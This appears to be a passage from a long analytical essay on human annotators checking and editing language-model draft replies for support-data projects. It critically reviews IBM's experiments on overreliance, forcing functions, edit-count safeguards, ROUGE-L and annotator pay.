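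One of the unlogged cases came from the question about a retiree's health benefits. In this version of the task, the participant had to answer before seeing the draft, and wrote, "I am sorry but I do not have that information." The draft then appeared, with the unsupported claim that benefits would shrink or end depending on the person's income unless they signed up. In the final reply, the participant no longer admitted to not knowing, but told the customer to sign up with the new employer and confidently repeated the false warning about income in different words.

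Some of the 45 cases may be less worrying. A person can select text and copy it with the keyboard without touching the button. When the draft was sound, the scorers may also have mistaken a coincidental similarity for use of the draft. Either way, a company that relied on the button alone would measure overreliance poorly. Comparing the wording of the draft and the reply would catch direct copying but could miss a rephrased claim like the one about income.

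### Pasting from the document instead

Participants who underrelied on the drafts by ignoring sound ones often pasted long passages from the reference document into the reply, whether or not the passages were relevant. In the vacation task, the customer asked whether a flexible schedule would affect vacation. One participant ignored the two-sentence draft and copied a large section listing vacation days by years of service, which did not answer the question.

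Other participants used a sound draft but added text that made the answer harder to find. One reply about reimbursement went on to include text about retirees' medical plans, enrolment options and a filing deadline of December 31, although the draft had already answered the question.

A reply that pastes in a long policy passage does less damage than a false one because its content comes from the company's own policy. If the passage includes the answer, the reply can earn all six points on the rubric, since it is grounded, accurate and complete. The gold responses had to contain only relevant information, but the rubric didn't require this of participants' replies. A model fine-tuned on many such replies might learn to recite policy to customers, and this would be hard to detect from these scores.

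The 2023 version by Ashktorab and colleagues proposes an alert for replies that are far too long for the question. This alert is also untested, but it would be simple to build because checking a reply's length is much easier than checking whether it is true.

### Kept text explains about half of the drop

It would be natural to read the loss of 1.43 points as the cost of overreliance. The published figures rule this out. Suppose that every reply that used a faulty draft had scored zero, which is harsher than the rubric would normally be. These replies made up 13.3% of those written with a faulty draft, and replies with a sound draft averaged 5.77, so the loss would be:

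0.133 × 5.77 ≈ 0.77

At least 0.66 points of the difference must therefore have a cause other than text kept from the faulty draft. If the replies that copied the draft scored zero, the other replies averaged about 5.0. If the copied replies scored higher, the others averaged less than that. People who correctly rejected a faulty draft still wrote worse replies than people who had a sound one.

One likely reason is that they had no good draft to copy. The researchers chose the four sound drafts because they were complete and accurate, so someone who pasted one without reading the document would get close to full marks. In the 2023 version, participants with a sound draft and no forcing function used the draft every time and averaged exactly 6.0. With a faulty draft, a conscientious participant had to write the answer alone and could easily lose two points by omitting a detail. The 5.77 therefore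 reflects the quality of the drafts at least as much as how carefully participants checked them.

The questions may also have differed in difficulty. No question appeared with a sound draft for some participants and a faulty one for others, so comparing faulty drafts with sound ones also means comparing two different sets of four questions. The faulty set looks harder. The correct reply to the maternity leave question was to admit not knowing, and the correct reply to the partial day off question was to explain that the customer had misunderstood what counts as a leave of absence. The vacation question needed only a direct answer from the document. Models and people may well find the same questions hard, in which case some of the low scores on questions with faulty drafts would be due to the questions' difficulty rather than the drafts.

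Other experiments show that the choice of questions can matter a lot. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw neither sources nor an explanation agreed with 78.2% of a model's wrong answers but only 67.2% of its right ones. The researchers attributed this to their deliberate choice of questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants correctly handled 82% of the suggestions with altered digits, but only 31% of those that broke one of the reporting rules. Only 21% accepted the correct suggestion for one difficult table.

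The statistical analysis does not solve this problem. Its model has a term for each person but none for each question, so the confidence interval reflects chance differences between replies but does not account for there being only eight questions. Ashktorab and colleagues do not publish the average score for each question, so a reader can't see whether one or two hard questions produced most of the drop. Researchers could settle this in a later experiment by writing a sound and a faulty draft for every question and assigning them at random.

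### Reliance types that do not add up

Ashktorab and colleagues also sorted the participants by how they used drafts over all eight tasks. The totals below are out of 48.

| Type | People | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliers | 9 | 43.33 |
| Underreliers | 13 | 42.77 |
| Overreliers | 6 | 36.00 |
| Both overreliers and underreliers | 6 | 34.33 |

Overreliers used at least one faulty draft, underreliers used no sound drafts, and appropriate reliers used at least one sound draft and no faulty ones.

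The number of underreliers cannot be right. Counting those who were also overreliers, 19 people reportedly never used a sound draft. Each of them saw four, so at least 76 sound drafts should have gone unused, but the usage figures imply only about 11. The researchers may have counted everyone who ignored a sound draft at least once, but 11 unused drafts cannot come from 19 people either. The 2023 figures have the same fault, since they imply three unused sound drafts but include four people who used none.

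The mistake affects the paper's conclusion that underreliance does little harm to quality. If most of the supposed underreliers used the sound drafts, they behaved much like the appropriate reliers, and that alone would give the two groups similar scores. The pasted passages are better evidence on this point than the group averages.

The number of overreliers is at least consistent with the other figures, since 12 people could have used faulty drafts about 18 times between them. The test comparing the four types has a different weakness. It uses one total per person, but the researchers analysed 272 rows as if they were independent, which suggests that each person's total appears eight times. They report an F statistic (a measure of how far groups differ relative to the variation within them) of 110. If the rows are simple repeats, the value for 34 people would be 110 × 30/268, or about 12.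 That is still far more than chance would normally produce, so the error makes the result look more certain than it is but does not overturn it.

Some of the difference, but apparently not all, follows from defining overreliers as people who kept text that the rubric penalises. The 12 overreliers averaged about 35 points and everyone else 43, a gap of nearly 8. Overreliers kept an average of one and a half faulty drafts each. If each of those replies earned one point, as the copied hotel draft does in the example above, they would account for roughly 6 points of the gap. The rest would have to come from the overreliers' other replies, which suggests that people who keep faulty text also do somewhat weaker work elsewhere. A company could give extra review to all the work of anyone caught keeping an unsupported claim, although 12 people are too few to confirm the pattern.

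### More alert than working annotators

Half of the drafts in the experiment were faulty, and the instructions warned about errors. Participants seem to have noticed the faults. On a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), they rated the drafts' accuracy at 4.36 on average and their own ability to give accurate answers at 5.84. One participant in the 2023 version found the drafts so unreliable that they had to read the whole document anyway. An annotator whose drafts are nearly always right has much less reason to read the whole document.

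Research on trust in AI tools mostly supports this reasoning. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed at one, three or five of ten diagrams. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task with a 50-cent reward. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But these people saw every result, whereas the IBM participants had to discover the errors themselves.

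Beck and colleagues found no such effect on checking. They set the first three suggestions to be either all correct or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the next seven.

Research on visual search gives another reason to expect more misses when faults are rare. People looking for a target, such as a weapon in a bag, miss rare targets more often than common ones. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People needed more evidence before reporting a target when it was rare than when it appeared about half the time, especially if they learned after each attempt whether they had been right. Annotators seldom get such feedback, which could weaken the effect. But the effect persisted without feedback in an experiment reported in *Low prevalence targets are primarily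 missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026). Participants looked for a letter T among Ls and missed more targets when 10% of trials contained one than when 50% did. Most of the difference seemed to come from wandering attention. Checking a reply against a leave policy is a very different task, but reviewing hundreds of drafts is at least as likely to cause boredom as searching hundreds of letter displays.

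The IBM participants had only eight drafts to check, and many knew or cared about HR matters, so their 13% is more likely to understate than overstate the miss rate in a long annotation project. The size of the difference is unknown. The age of the drafting models adds to the uncertainty. Flan-T5-XXL wrote only a sentence or two, and when its answers were faulty, the main claim was often wrong. Current models write longer drafts with fewer errors, so an unsupported clause may sit among several correct sentences and be easier to miss.

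Everyone saw a draft in every task, so the experiment did not compare these replies with ones written entirely by hand. The software recorded how long people took, but Ashktorab and colleagues report no times, and the results cannot show whether drafts saved any work once people had checked them. The researchers also did not fine-tune a model on the 272 replies, which leaves open whether a contradictory reply about a hotel would teach a model the false rule, the true one or both.

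## Making annotators think before they accept the draft

Ashktorab and colleagues tested three cognitive forcing functions in the IBM experiment, and none clearly helped. They had taken the idea from an experiment on food choices, where it worked better.

The idea of making people think before they accept an answer comes from medicine. Doctors often recognise a disease from experience, but relying on experience can mislead them, so researchers have tried checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea to AI suggestions. They argued that people seldom weigh each suggestion on its merits, because that takes effort, and instead decide how far to follow the AI from a general impression of how good it is.

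### Finding the carbohydrates on a plate

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, the worker had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested answers, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing a different ingredient.

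Each worker tried two designs. Some designs showed the suggestion immediately with an explanation. Others used forcing functions, which made workers click to see the suggestion, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another version had no AI. The table shows how well workers identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
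|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions prevented a little less than half of the damage. But they did not improve results overall, and judging by the averages, people did slightly worse with them when the AI was right (about 67% correct, against 72% without them). For the full decision, including the replacement, people followed 26% of the wrong suggestions with a forcing function and 30% without one, a difference that could easily be chance.

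The evidence that people disliked the forcing functions is mixed, though later papers often repeat the claim. Workers found these designs more complex, but their ratings of how much they would like to use them were not significantly lower than for the simpler designs (an average of 3.62 out of 5, against 3.78). The stronger evidence is a correlation in which people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. Among workers who said they enjoy demanding mental work, the forcing functions cut overreliance from 77% to 57%, and these workers did like them significantly less. Among the others, the fall from 50% to 37% was not significant.

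The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than simply waiting.

### Formulate, Highlight and Read First

Ashktorab and colleagues adapted the idea to drafted replies. Each participant had one of three versions, which appeared in half of that person's tasks:

- With Formulate, participants wrote and submitted their own reply before they saw the draft. They could then keep their reply, use the draft or combine the two.
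- With Highlight, the software coloured the sentences in the reference document that were most similar in meaning to the draft. It measured similarity with a language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers.
- With Read First, participants saw the document on its own before the conversation and the draft.

Formulate copies the food experiment's decide-first design but requires much more work. Choosing an ingredient from a list takes seconds, whereas writing a support reply is the work the draft was supposed to save. An annotator who writes a proper reply first every time gets little from the draft except a second opinion.

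Highlight is hardly a forcing function, because people can ignore the colours. It is closer to a reading aid.

### No clear benefit

The table gives the p-values for the main tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05.

| Question | Quality of replies | Use of drafts |
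|---|---|---|
| Did having a step make a difference overall? | .079 | .831 |
| Did it change the effect of a faulty draft? | .508 | .538 |
| Did that change depend on the kind of step? | .157 | .117 |

Ashktorab and colleagues predicted that each step would offset the harm from faulty drafts and make people use them less. They rejected both predictions based on the results in the last row.

They nevertheless write in their list of contributions that the presence of a step "improved overall data quality". That claim is too strong given p = .079. The published statistics imply a gain of roughly 0.3 points out of 6, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.6. Even if the gain is real, it is about a fifth of the 1.43-point drop caused by a faulty draft.

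The results give a company no reason to expect these steps to work, but the experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect on overreliance. Participants used only about 18 of the 136 faulty drafts they saw. Suppose half of the 136 came with a step, and people used 6 of those and 12 of the rest. The step would have halved overreliance, yet a standard test would not find the difference significant.

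### What participants said about the steps

One participant complained that the highlighting almost always missed the passage with the answer. This is likely when the draft is wrong, because the method highlights sentences that resemble the draft, whether or not they answer the customer's question. If a draft wrongly allows the corporate card for a personal trip, the software may highlight a sentence about the corporate card but not the rule about personal trips. An annotator who reads only the highlighted text could then become more confident in the error. Another participant liked Highlight because it let them skip the rest of the article, which is risky for the same reason. Highlighting sentences relevant to the customer's question would avoid this problem, but the researchers did not test that approach.

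Read First gave one person "time to pause and read", but another found it repetitive because the document appeared again on the next page. The order may also have been a weakness, because people read several hundred words before they knew what the customer wanted and so had no reason to notice the one detail that mattered. Ashktorab and colleagues do not describe checking whether people had read the document.

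Participants also disagreed about Formulate. One used the draft to confirm their own answer, while another found it quicker to check a draft against the document than to write a reply. Writing an answer first gives little protection if that answer is weak. The participant who first told the retiree that they did not have the information had nothing to compare with the draft's false warning about losing benefits, and adopted it.

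### Did Formulate make people lazier afterwards?

In tasks without the step, the Formulate group used 61.4% of drafts and the Highlight group 42.3%. Ashktorab and colleagues caution that people who had found it tiring to write their own replies may have saved effort by relying on the draft whenever it appeared immediately. If so, a forcing function could improve some replies and make others worse.

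The evidence for this is weak. The text and a figure caption both call the difference significant, but its p-value is .0907. The comparison is also between different people, with only about 11 in each group, and some may have been more willing to use drafts from the start.

People used 52% of drafts overall, so the Highlight group was about as far below the average as the Formulate group was above it. The Highlight group may be the unusual one, if poor highlighting made its members suspicious of the drafts.

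It is also possible that Formulate reduced the use of drafts only while it was present, since someone who has just written a reply has less need of a draft. The effect of having a step on draft use depended significantly on the kind of step (p = .008), but this fits either explanation. The experiment did not include a group that never had any step, which would have shown normal draft use.

Comparing people's use of drafts before and after they first saw Formulate would test the explanation. The task order was random, so some people must have done tasks without the step before then. If they were saving effort, their use of drafts should have risen only after they saw Formulate. Ashktorab and colleagues do not report this comparison.

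Using drafts more often is not necessarily overreliance, since half of the drafts were sound. But if the 61.4% weights sound and faulty drafts equally, the Formulate group must have used at least 23% of the faulty ones, compared with 13% in the whole experiment. That would be about five replies, which is too few to base a policy on.

### Newer trials with model-written text

Two experiments from 2026 tested forcing functions on longer texts written by language models. Neither involved support replies, but both required people to judge text against source material.

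In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people each wrote an essay about the four-day working week from summaries of four sources. One group could have a chatbot write text from the start. A second could ask it for guidance but could not have it write text until their essay contained a position and a supporting claim. A third could have it write text after the same delay, whatever they had written. A fourth had no AI. Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages against the same sources without help. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew an unjustified conclusion from it.

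The people who had to develop an argument first spent longer on the essay but less time checking the passages, so their total time was about the same. They were about as good at spotting flawed passages as the group with the fixed delay, and better at naming the kind of error. The clearest benefit was faster checking, possibly because writing had taught them what the sources said. However, Su and colleagues recruited the fixed-delay group later, so assignment to these two groups was not random.

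For support data, this suggests a less time-consuming form of Formulate. An annotator who writes several replies from one document could answer the first question without a draft and have drafts for the rest. She would spend time reading once per document instead of once per reply. Nobody seems to have tested this.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. After making a first judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to choose the most important step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group pressed a button to continue.

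Overreliance was lowest in the group asked the question about assumptions. That group differed significantly only from the group that imagined a step failing, which had the highest rate, and not from the control group. According to the abstract, however, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively.

A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts even this: the odds of an accurate judgement in the assumptions group were less than half those in the control group. This analysis also reverses the order of all four groups in the raw figures, and it shows people being more accurate on tasks with planted errors, where the raw figures show them being less accurate. Perhaps the researchers accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate judgements, in which case the question about assumptions did help, but the published results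 are not enough to tell.

Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people as they worked. Both kinds of question made participants go back to source material they had barely looked at. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it, then noticed that the plan assumed information missing from the source. Annotators need to notice unsupported claims in the same way, so a question that can only be answered from the document seems more promising than a delay. For example, the interface could ask which sentence in the document supports the number of weeks in a drafted reply.

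A lighter intervention is to show writers how much of the AI's text they are reusing. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an editor that does this, and it made users more aware of what they had borrowed. Only four people tried it, and the study included no wrong suggestions.

### Sources help, explanations persuade

An interface can make a claim easier to check instead of adding a step. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of a model that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model.

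| What the model showed | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but most of that reduction disappeared when people also saw an explanation. A fluent explanation from a language model may add more claims to check instead of making the answer easier to check.

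Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When the model was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but left them closed. Some of this gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open sources. People also spent about twice as long on questions where they opened a source.

Some explanations contradicted the answer they were meant to support, for example by giving population figures that did not add up. People agreed with 69.7% of these wrong answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

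Annotators of support data already have the source on the screen, so supplying it won't bring the same benefit. Linking each claim in the draft to the exact sentence that supports it might, because it would help annotators find that sentence faster. The links would have to be accurate, since a link to a passage that only sounds similar would repeat the fault of Highlight. The results are also evidence against having the model justify its draft to the annotator, at least without such links.

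### Asking only when the model is unsure

Because forcing functions take time, Ashktorab and colleagues recommend using them only when the model's confidence is not high. Buçinca and colleagues had proposed something similar that also depends on how much each person enjoys demanding mental work. Neither team tested its proposal. In the food experiment, one of the simpler designs showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain, but this alone did not significantly improve people's decisions.

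Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested another way to show uncertainty, colouring the words to which the language model had assigned a low probability. Their 400 participants answered questions from a law school admission test, saw advice that was right half the time, and answered again. The colouring made people resist wrong advice more often, but they also tended to follow right advice less, and the overall balance between the two did not improve significantly. A plain reminder to verify the advice did improve the balance, though it did not help in another task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. Annotators who see the reminder hundreds of times would be especially likely to ignore it.

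Everyone in this experiment answered alone before seeing the advice, much as with Formulate, and many still chose badly between their own answer and the advice. Their accuracy on the law school questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1%, but it would have reached 62.1% if they had always followed whichever was right.

The larger difficulty is that a model can be confident and wrong. A word's probability reflects how expected the word is, not whether the document supports it. For example, the invented shop policy does not mention postage, but a model that has seen many shops offer free returns may still write "return postage is free" with high confidence. The interface would then show the claim without a forcing function, and annotators who know how the system works might even take the absence of a question as a sign that the draft is safe.

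A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose annotators receive 1,000 faulty drafts and miss 13% of them, or 130. Suppose also that a forcing function reduces misses by a quarter, as it reduced overreliance in the food experiment, and that the model is unsure about 60% of the faulty drafts. If annotators are equally likely to miss either kind, the number of missed drafts falls to:

130 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.25) ≈ 110

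Using the forcing function on every draft would reduce the number to about 98, but it would also interrupt annotators when the draft is sound. Both figures are based on an assumed benefit that did not appear for support replies in the IBM experiment.

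## A production annotation project with two groups of annotators

IBM used safeguards other than forcing functions when it produced document-based conversations in bulk. Rosenthal and colleagues followed the project from May 2024 to May 2025. Seven annotators at IBM wrote about 1,500 conversations, and 40 annotators at an outside company wrote about 5,000, all with drafts from a model. Nobody planted faults in the drafts, so there is no measure of how often annotators missed faults. The project is still the best available record of what happens when a company manages this work by counting edits.

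### Questions chosen to defeat the model

The project's main purpose was to make test data. In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) turned 110 of the internal annotators' conversations into a public benchmark with 842 replies to questions about Wikipedia articles, financial advice, government services and cloud software. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the other accepted conversations could become training data. IBM also planned to train a future version of its Granite models on the benchmark itself, according to IBM Research's *A benchmark for evaluating conversational RAG*.

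A benchmark needs questions that models get wrong, so the instructions described good conversations as containing questions whose drafts need editing. Annotators could also discard a question if the model answered it correctly at once. They therefore edited a much larger share of drafts than would need editing if ordinary customers asked the questions.

A company that wants fine-tuning data should not copy this rule, because many customers ask easy questions and the resulting dataset would contain few of them with plain answers.

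*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the benchmark, comes closer to customer support by adding documents from the websites of banks and telecoms companies. It contains 666 conversations, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, still wrote the drafts. The researchers warn that the small group of annotators and the choice of drafting model have probably left biases in the data. Some of this bias is unavoidable when people edit drafts, because the finished reply keeps every choice of fact and wording that the annotator saw no reason to change.

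### Twelve passages in ten minutes

The annotators worked in RAGAPHENE. They wrote each question as a customer would, without first seeing a document, and then corrected the model's draft reply. The tool attached at least three passages to each draft, and every further search returned nine more. If the question was "What time does the bank open?" and the draft gave the hours of one branch as though there were no others, the annotator would edit the draft to ask which branch the customer meant. Annotators couldn't change a question after moving on to the next one, because later questions built on it.

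An annotator who follows the instructions must read or at least skim about 12 passages in each turn. Katsis and colleagues cut the documents into passages of up to 512 tokens (words and parts of words), or roughly 380 English words. Reading 12 passages of that length carefully would take close to 20 minutes. But internal annotators reported spending 60 to 75 minutes on a conversation, and their conversations averaged 7.6 turns, which leaves eight to ten minutes for all the work in a turn. Some passages are much shorter, and annotators can dismiss irrelevant ones at a glance, but they must still have skimmed much of the text they were supposed to check the draft against.

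Rosenthal and colleagues cite interviews by Hanafi and others in which professional annotators found the work mentally exhausting because it has so many layers. Besides reading, the annotator has to invent a question that follows naturally from the last one, make sure it calls for new passages, and correct the reply, all at once. A project manager can't easily split these jobs among different people, since each question depends on the replies before it.

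### Safeguards that mostly count things

RAGAPHENE has several features meant to keep quality up:

- The editor shows which words the annotator has added to the model's draft and which she has removed.
- A button highlights words that the draft and the passages share.
- Hints appear when she has edited few drafts, left passages unmarked or used the same passages too often.
- A checklist with statistics about the conversation appears before she exports it.
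- Automatic comments tell the reviewer about missing labels, too few passages or too few edits. A conversation with n questions should have at least 2 × (n − 1) different relevant passages.
- A second annotator reviews the conversation, corrects replies and labels, and accepts or rejects the whole. Reviewers can leave comments for the author.

Only the highlighting and the human review directly check whether the document supports a claim, and the highlighting matches words rather than meanings. The hints and automatic comments count edits, labels and passages, so an annotator can satisfy all of them and still leave an unsupported sentence in place. Reviewers can delete a claim that the attached passages don't support, but they can't search for more passages on the review screen, so they can't look for a rule that both the model and the author overlooked. IBM Research planned to add citations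 for individual sentences, which would make claims easier to check.

In a survey, 24 external and all seven internal annotators rated how much quality would suffer if IBM removed each feature, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Both groups rated the ability to edit the draft highly (4.25 external, 4.29 internal). Internal annotators rated the highlighting highest, at 4.71, while external annotators gave it 3.96. The groups differed most on the hints, which internal annotators rated 4.29 and external annotators 2.88. The ratings that Fadnis and colleagues published for 31 annotators match the two groups pooled, so they are not a second survey. These ratings are opinions, and nobody tested how removing a feature affected the replies.

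One annotator told Fadnis and colleagues that marking passages as relevant might help whoever uses the data but was unnecessary for creating it. This view is worrying because an annotator who hasn't decided which passages matter has nothing to check the reply against. In the same survey, all seven internal annotators said they dealt with the passages before editing the reply, as instructed. Some external annotators gave a different order, including three of the ten who had each made more than 100 conversations.

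### What ROUGE-L measures

To separate major from minor edits, Rosenthal and colleagues compared each draft with the edited reply using ROUGE-L, a measure of how much text two passages share. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, though other words may come in between. If that series has L words, the draft has m and the edited reply has n, the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

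An unchanged draft scores 1, and a reply that shares no words with the draft scores 0, so a low score means a major edit.

This measure has a weakness. Suppose the draft for the invented shop, which allows 30 days for returns, is "You have 60 days to return the shoes."

| Edited reply | L | ROUGE-L | Is the error gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have 30 days to return the shoes. | 7 | 0.88 | Yes |
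| You have 60 days to return the shoes. Our policy gives 30 days. | 8 | 0.76 | No |
| We will take the shoes back within 60 days. | 2 | 0.24 | No |

The edit that fixes the reply changes one word and looks like a typo correction, while the edit that changes most of the words keeps the false number. Edit size is nearly useless for judging whether an annotator has removed unsupported content, because correcting a wrong number, date or "not" changes so little text. Rosenthal and colleagues considered major edits more important than minor ones, which makes sense when the aim is to find questions the model had serious trouble answering.

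### Longer conversations, similar effort per turn

After a pilot, both groups wrote conversations for the main task. Rosenthal and colleagues also had a language model write 200 conversations with no human involved. The first five rows of the table give averages per conversation or totals from before IBM's review.

| | Internal | External | Fully synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 127 | 491 | 200 |
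| Turns | 7.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Edited replies | 7.0 | 3.0 | – |
| Searches | 12.7 | 6.2 | – |
| Different relevant passages | 17.1 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| Accepted in review | 87% | 69% | 72% |
| Reported minutes to create one | 60–75 | 30–45 | – |

Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that close contact with the researchers led the internal annotators to produce better conversations and spend more time on them. But the internal conversations were nearly twice as long, and much of the difference disappears when measured per turn. Internal annotators ran 1.7 searches and took 8 to 10 minutes per turn, while external annotators ran 1.5 searches and took 7 to 11 minutes. The times are rough, because people estimated them from memory and may have had other conversations in mind, but there is no sign in them that the external annotators rushed each reply.

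In the survey, 15 of the 24 external annotators and three of the seven internal ones said they read 6 to 12 passages per turn. On average, the external annotators reported reading fewer passages than the internal ones. Only internal annotators complained about the amount, and one wrote, "Way too much reading and re-reading is involved." Annotators may overstate how much they read because they know the instructions require them to read everything, so software logs would be better evidence.

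Internal annotators still edited more replies than external annotators, 92% compared with 71%. The external annotators may have let more faults through, but they may also have asked easier questions or received better drafts. The instructions also strongly affect how many replies are edited. In the pilot, internal annotators edited 41% of replies and external annotators 28%. The researchers then told both groups that their conversations were too easy, asked for questions difficult enough that the draft would need editing, and added the hints and the checklist. After these changes, the share of edited replies more than doubled in both groups.

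Harder questions produce more faulty drafts, so many of the new edits were probably necessary. But an annotator can also reword a good sentence because they have been asked for edits, see a hint when there are too few, and know that the reviewer will see the count. The published counts don't distinguish necessary edits from unnecessary ones.

### Pay, experience and contact all differed

IBM paid internal annotators by the hour. External annotators received a fixed sum for each accepted conversation and might have to redo a poor one without further pay. Internal annotators could message the researchers and talk to them on video calls, while the external annotators' questions and feedback all went through a representative of their company. The internal group was also more experienced. Five of the seven had worked in annotation for at least five years, while 16 of the 24 external annotators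 who answered the survey had less than three years' experience.

Any of these differences could explain a gap in quality, and the study can't separate their effects. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that it was not a controlled experiment and that pay may have affected the results, but they still credit the feedback in their conclusions. A company could test this by randomly giving half of its external annotators direct contact with the researchers while paying everyone the same way.

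Pay by the piece is a possible cause because it can reward haste. Suppose a careful conversation takes 45 minutes and a hasty one 30, and reviewers accept 90% of the careful ones and 70% of the hasty ones. The careful annotator gets paid for 1.2 conversations per hour and the hasty one for 1.4, even though reviewers reject three times as large a share of the hasty annotator's work. Annotators also lose no pay for an unsupported claim that the reviewer misses, so they have an incentive to focus on what reviewers notice, which in this project included the number of edits.

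Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but it doesn't reward finding errors. Feedback could do more if it showed annotators the unsupported claims they had missed. The post-pilot feedback that Rosenthal and colleagues describe was mostly about making questions harder and passages more varied.

The external group's acceptance rate also overstates the quality of its work, because the annotation company rejected 309 of the group's 800 conversations before sending IBM the remaining 491. The internal annotators' work went through no such filter. IBM reviewed 251 of the 491 and accepted 69% of those. If that sample was typical, only about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both checks.

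### What reviewers rejected and changed

Acceptance is a weak measure of whether replies are grounded. Katsis and colleagues report that reviewers rejected internal conversations because they were incoherent or drew on too few passages. One reviewer wrote of an external conversation, "Rejected because there are no edits at all." Rosenthal and colleagues argue that edit counts must reflect quality because the counts agree with reviewers' decisions, but this is partly circular when reviewers reject conversations for having too few edits. The reviewers were also the internal annotators, who may have preferred their own group's style.

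This helps explain why fully synthetic conversations passed about as often as external ones. Reviewers looked at only 75 of them, so the difference between 72% and 69% could easily be chance. A model can write a smooth conversation on one topic and still include unsupported claims.

The automatic comments predicted rejection only moderately well. They appeared on 74% of the rejected external conversations but on 60% of the accepted ones. If these percentages describe the same 251 conversations, reviewers rejected about 36% of those with a comment and 23% of those without.

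Accepted external conversations averaged 3.4 edited replies after review, compared with 2.9 for all external conversations submitted for review. Reviewers' corrections may not explain the increase, because the 3.4 excludes 78 rejected conversations that the 2.9 includes. If those 78 averaged 1.8 edited replies, removing them would have raised the average to 3.4 even if reviewers had corrected nothing.

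The benchmark figures don't have this problem because they cover the same 842 replies before and after review. Reviewers changed 264 of them (31%), but the number that differed from the model's draft rose only from 778 to 799. Before review, 64 replies still matched the draft, so experienced annotators had already edited at least 200 of the 264.

If reviewers never restored an original draft, they changed 33% of the unedited replies and 31% of the edited ones. Whether the author had edited a reply would then barely predict whether a colleague would find something else to change. In the accepted synthetic conversations, reviewers changed an average of 2.0 replies per conversation, which is also about a third if those conversations had the usual number of turns.

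Katsis and colleagues don't report what the reviewers changed, so the 31% can't be read as a miss rate. The reviewers may have removed unsupported claims, added missing details or merely adjusted the style. The similar rates could even reflect how often reviewers feel they ought to change something. A project could find out with little extra work by having reviewers record a reason for each correction.

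One published figure suggests that some of the edits made before review were unnecessary. For the replies that reviewers changed, average ROUGE-L similarity to the draft rose from 59.5 to 69.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. Under Katsis and colleagues' own definition, this means that review brought the replies closer to the model's wording, though they present it alongside the rise in repaired replies as if it meant more repair. Reviewers may have undone some needless rewriting, or the second figure may compare different versions of the replies.

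Reviewing a conversation took 30 to 45 minutes, as long as an external annotator needed to write one. For a company that chose drafts to save time, a second full reading this long makes sense only if reviewers spend the time checking the claims in the replies.

### How faithful the finished replies were

The best evidence on grounding comes from a separate evaluation of 20 of the benchmark's conversations. Three annotators rated each reply from 1 to 4 without knowing its source. The edited replies averaged 3.8 for faithfulness to the passages, while replies by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the strongest models at the time, averaged 3.5. An automatic faithfulness judge also scored the edited replies highest, at 0.86, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for Llama.

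This is a good result for replies that began as drafts from a much weaker model. However, the raters apparently came from the same pool as the people who wrote and reviewed the replies, so they may have had the same blind spots. Katsis and colleagues also used the median of the three ratings, so an unsupported claim that only one rater spotted would not lower the score.

The evaluation left out the original Mixtral drafts, so it can't show how much the editing improved them. IBM could still find out, because RAGAPHENE compares each edited reply with the model's draft. Raters who checked both versions against the passages could count the unsupported claims that annotators removed, kept and added.

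## What unsupported answers do to the fine-tuned model

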